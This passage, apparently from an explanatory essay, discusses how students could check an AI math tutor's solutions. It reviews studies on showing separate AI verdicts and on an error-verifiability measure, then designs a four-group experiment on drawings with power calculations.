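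Links in a tutor's drawing could likewise show where the 5 came from, but not that the tutor ignored another number in the question. Highlighted chain of thought also linked facts to the question, and students who saw it caught fewer mistakes. A link would probably help more if the student had to use it, for example by matching each length to the words that describe it.

### Show when the picture and the text disagree

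A tutor could also work out one answer from the text and another from the picture and show both. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested a similar idea with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. An AI assessed each car from its photographs alone, from its specifications alone, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate verdicts.

| Separate verdicts | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
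| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed, but hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agreed, and shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed, but hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Disagreed, and shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Seeing that the verdicts agreed made people more likely to follow the advice, whether or not it was right, but seeing disagreement had almost no effect.

The researchers had chosen the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the individual verdicts agreed. People treated agreement as confirmation, even though it didn't make the advice more likely to be correct. All the verdicts also came from the same model, so they weren't independent opinions. Because disagreement didn't make a mistake more likely either, the experiment can't show whether people would use a disagreement that did signal one.

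The researchers suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means. For example, a tutor could say that a triangle built from the question gives a height of 4 metres, while the tutor's solution gives 5.8. But students might come to assume that a solution without a warning is correct.

Warnings will also often be false if the tutor is usually right. In the earlier invented example, an independent drawing conflicts with 98% of wrong solutions and 10% of correct ones. If 30% of the solutions are wrong, about 81% of the conflicts point to a wrong solution, but that falls to about 23% if only 3% are wrong. Students who saw about three false warnings for every real one might start ignoring them.

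### Measuring whether an explanation helps

Zhu and colleagues use the term *error verifiability* for how well an explanation helps someone judge whether an answer is correct. To measure it, they sort answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether a person would have judged it correctly without the explanation. They then find the share of correct judgements in each group when people have the explanation, and average the four shares.

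The numbers here are invented, for a drawing instead of a written explanation.

| Group of solutions | Judged correctly with the drawing |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong, and missed without the drawing | 40% |
| Wrong, and caught without the drawing | 90% |
| Correct, but rejected without the drawing | 50% |
| Correct, and accepted without the drawing | 95% |

The score is (0.40 + 0.90 + 0.50 + 0.95)/4, or about 0.69. Someone who accepted everything would score 0.5, the same as guessing.

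Zhu and colleagues used this measure to test ways of rewriting a model's reasoning without changing its answer. Putting grade-school math solutions into numbered steps, formal prose or simpler language lowered the score every time, by 0.015 to 0.080. Comparing a solution with the model's other attempts, and pointing out where they disagreed, raised the score on both sets of math problems by 0.024 to 0.083. On factual questions, having a stronger model check each claim helped.

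This suggests that explanations help people catch mistakes only if they contain new information. If the same is true of drawings, redrawing a copied diagram more neatly won't help much, but a drawing made from the question might.

But AI models made nearly all of these judgements. In a smaller test, 19 undergraduates judged 83.6% of answers correctly without the reasoning and 80.9% with it. The AI judges that answered without thinking first improved from 55.0% to 84.8% with the reasoning. What helps an AI judge may do little for a person who could already check the answer.

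The measure is also awkward to use with people, because nobody can judge the same solution afresh a second time. Researchers would have to sort the solutions using other people's judgements. An experiment on drawings could more simply report the error detection rate, false alarm rate and d′.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could test whether drawings help students check an AI tutor by randomly assigning students to four groups and giving every group the same written solutions.

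| Group | What students have while checking | What a comparison with the first group would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No drawing | The question and the written solution | |
| Drawing from the solution | A diagram that the AI makes from its finished work | Whether an ordinary illustration informs or persuades |
| Drawing from the question | A diagram that a program makes from the given facts, which students can drag and measure | Whether an independent drawing exposes mistakes |
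| Own sketch | A diagram that they draw before the solution appears | Whether the effort of drawing helps |

The mistakes should come from a real tutor, since planted mistakes may be easier to spot. Experts would grade the solutions beforehand. The researchers should keep any faulty drawings, since students would encounter those in practice.

Most of the solutions should be correct, unlike in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. When students reject a solution, they should also name the faulty step, so that a lucky guess doesn't count as finding the mistake.

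Sketching takes time, and an extra two minutes on a question may by itself help a student catch more mistakes. The other groups should therefore spend the same amount of time on the question before they see the solution. A fifth group could write down an estimate instead of sketching, which would separate the effect of drawing from the effect of committing to an answer first.

Students asked to judge every solution would probably catch more mistakes than they would at home, since the learners in the statistics lessons rarely reported a chatbot's errors unprompted. In the experiment, researchers could first give a lesson in which reporting problems is optional, and only then ask students to judge the solutions.

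To measure lasting effects, the lessons would need to last several weeks. A couple of weeks after they ended, all four groups would check new solutions without drawings or AI help. If students came to depend on the drawings instead of learning the mathematics, their group might do best with its drawings and worst without them. Yan used a similar delay, giving the trainee teachers six items without AI about two weeks after the main experiment.

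### How many judgements would it need?

Suppose that students catch 60% of wrong solutions without a drawing, and researchers want to be able to detect an improvement to 70%. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The number of wrong solutions that each group must judge is

n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

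where p₁ is 0.6, p₂ is 0.7 and p is their average, 0.65. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% chance. This gives

n = [1.96√0.455 + 0.84√0.45]² / 0.01 ≈ 356

Students also have to judge the correct solutions, so the total depends on how often the tutor is wrong.

| Share of solutions that are wrong | Judgements per group | Judgements for four groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1,190 | 4,750 |
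| 10% | 3,560 | 14,200 |
| 3% | 11,900 | 47,500 |

The error rate in the last row is close to that of the handwriting tutor in the study by Kotalwar and colleagues. An experiment at that rate would be very expensive. Researchers could run the main experiment on harder problems, where the tutor is wrong more often, and use a smaller group to measure how much detection falls when mistakes are rare.

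These totals are minimums, because comparing each of the three drawing groups with the first group gives three chances of a false positive. Dividing the 5% risk among the three comparisons raises the 356 to about 475.

Detecting a change in d′ also takes more judgements. If the false alarm rate stays at 20%, raising the hit rate from 60% to 70% raises d′ from about 1.09 to 1.37. With 356 wrong solutions and 831 correct ones per group, the chance of detecting that change is a little over 60%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 540 wrong solutions per group, even without the correction for several comparisons.

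The formula also assumes that every judgement is independent, which isn't true when one student makes many of them. A careful student will tend to catch several mistakes, and a hurried one will miss several. If each student judges m wrong solutions, and r is the correlation between two of the same student's judgements, researchers have to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)r

With 20 solutions per student, 6 of them wrong, and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2. Each group would then have to judge 712 wrong solutions instead of 356. That takes 119 students per group, or 476 in total, before allowing for those who miss the delayed test.

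Solutions differ too, and recruiting more students doesn't make up for testing too few solutions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, accuracy varied much more from car to car than from person to person. People rejected wrong advice about 15 percentage points more often when the AI's separate verdicts disagreed, but the comparison used only eight cars of each kind, so the difference could have been due to chance. An experiment on drawings would need dozens of wrong solutions, each judged by students in all four groups.
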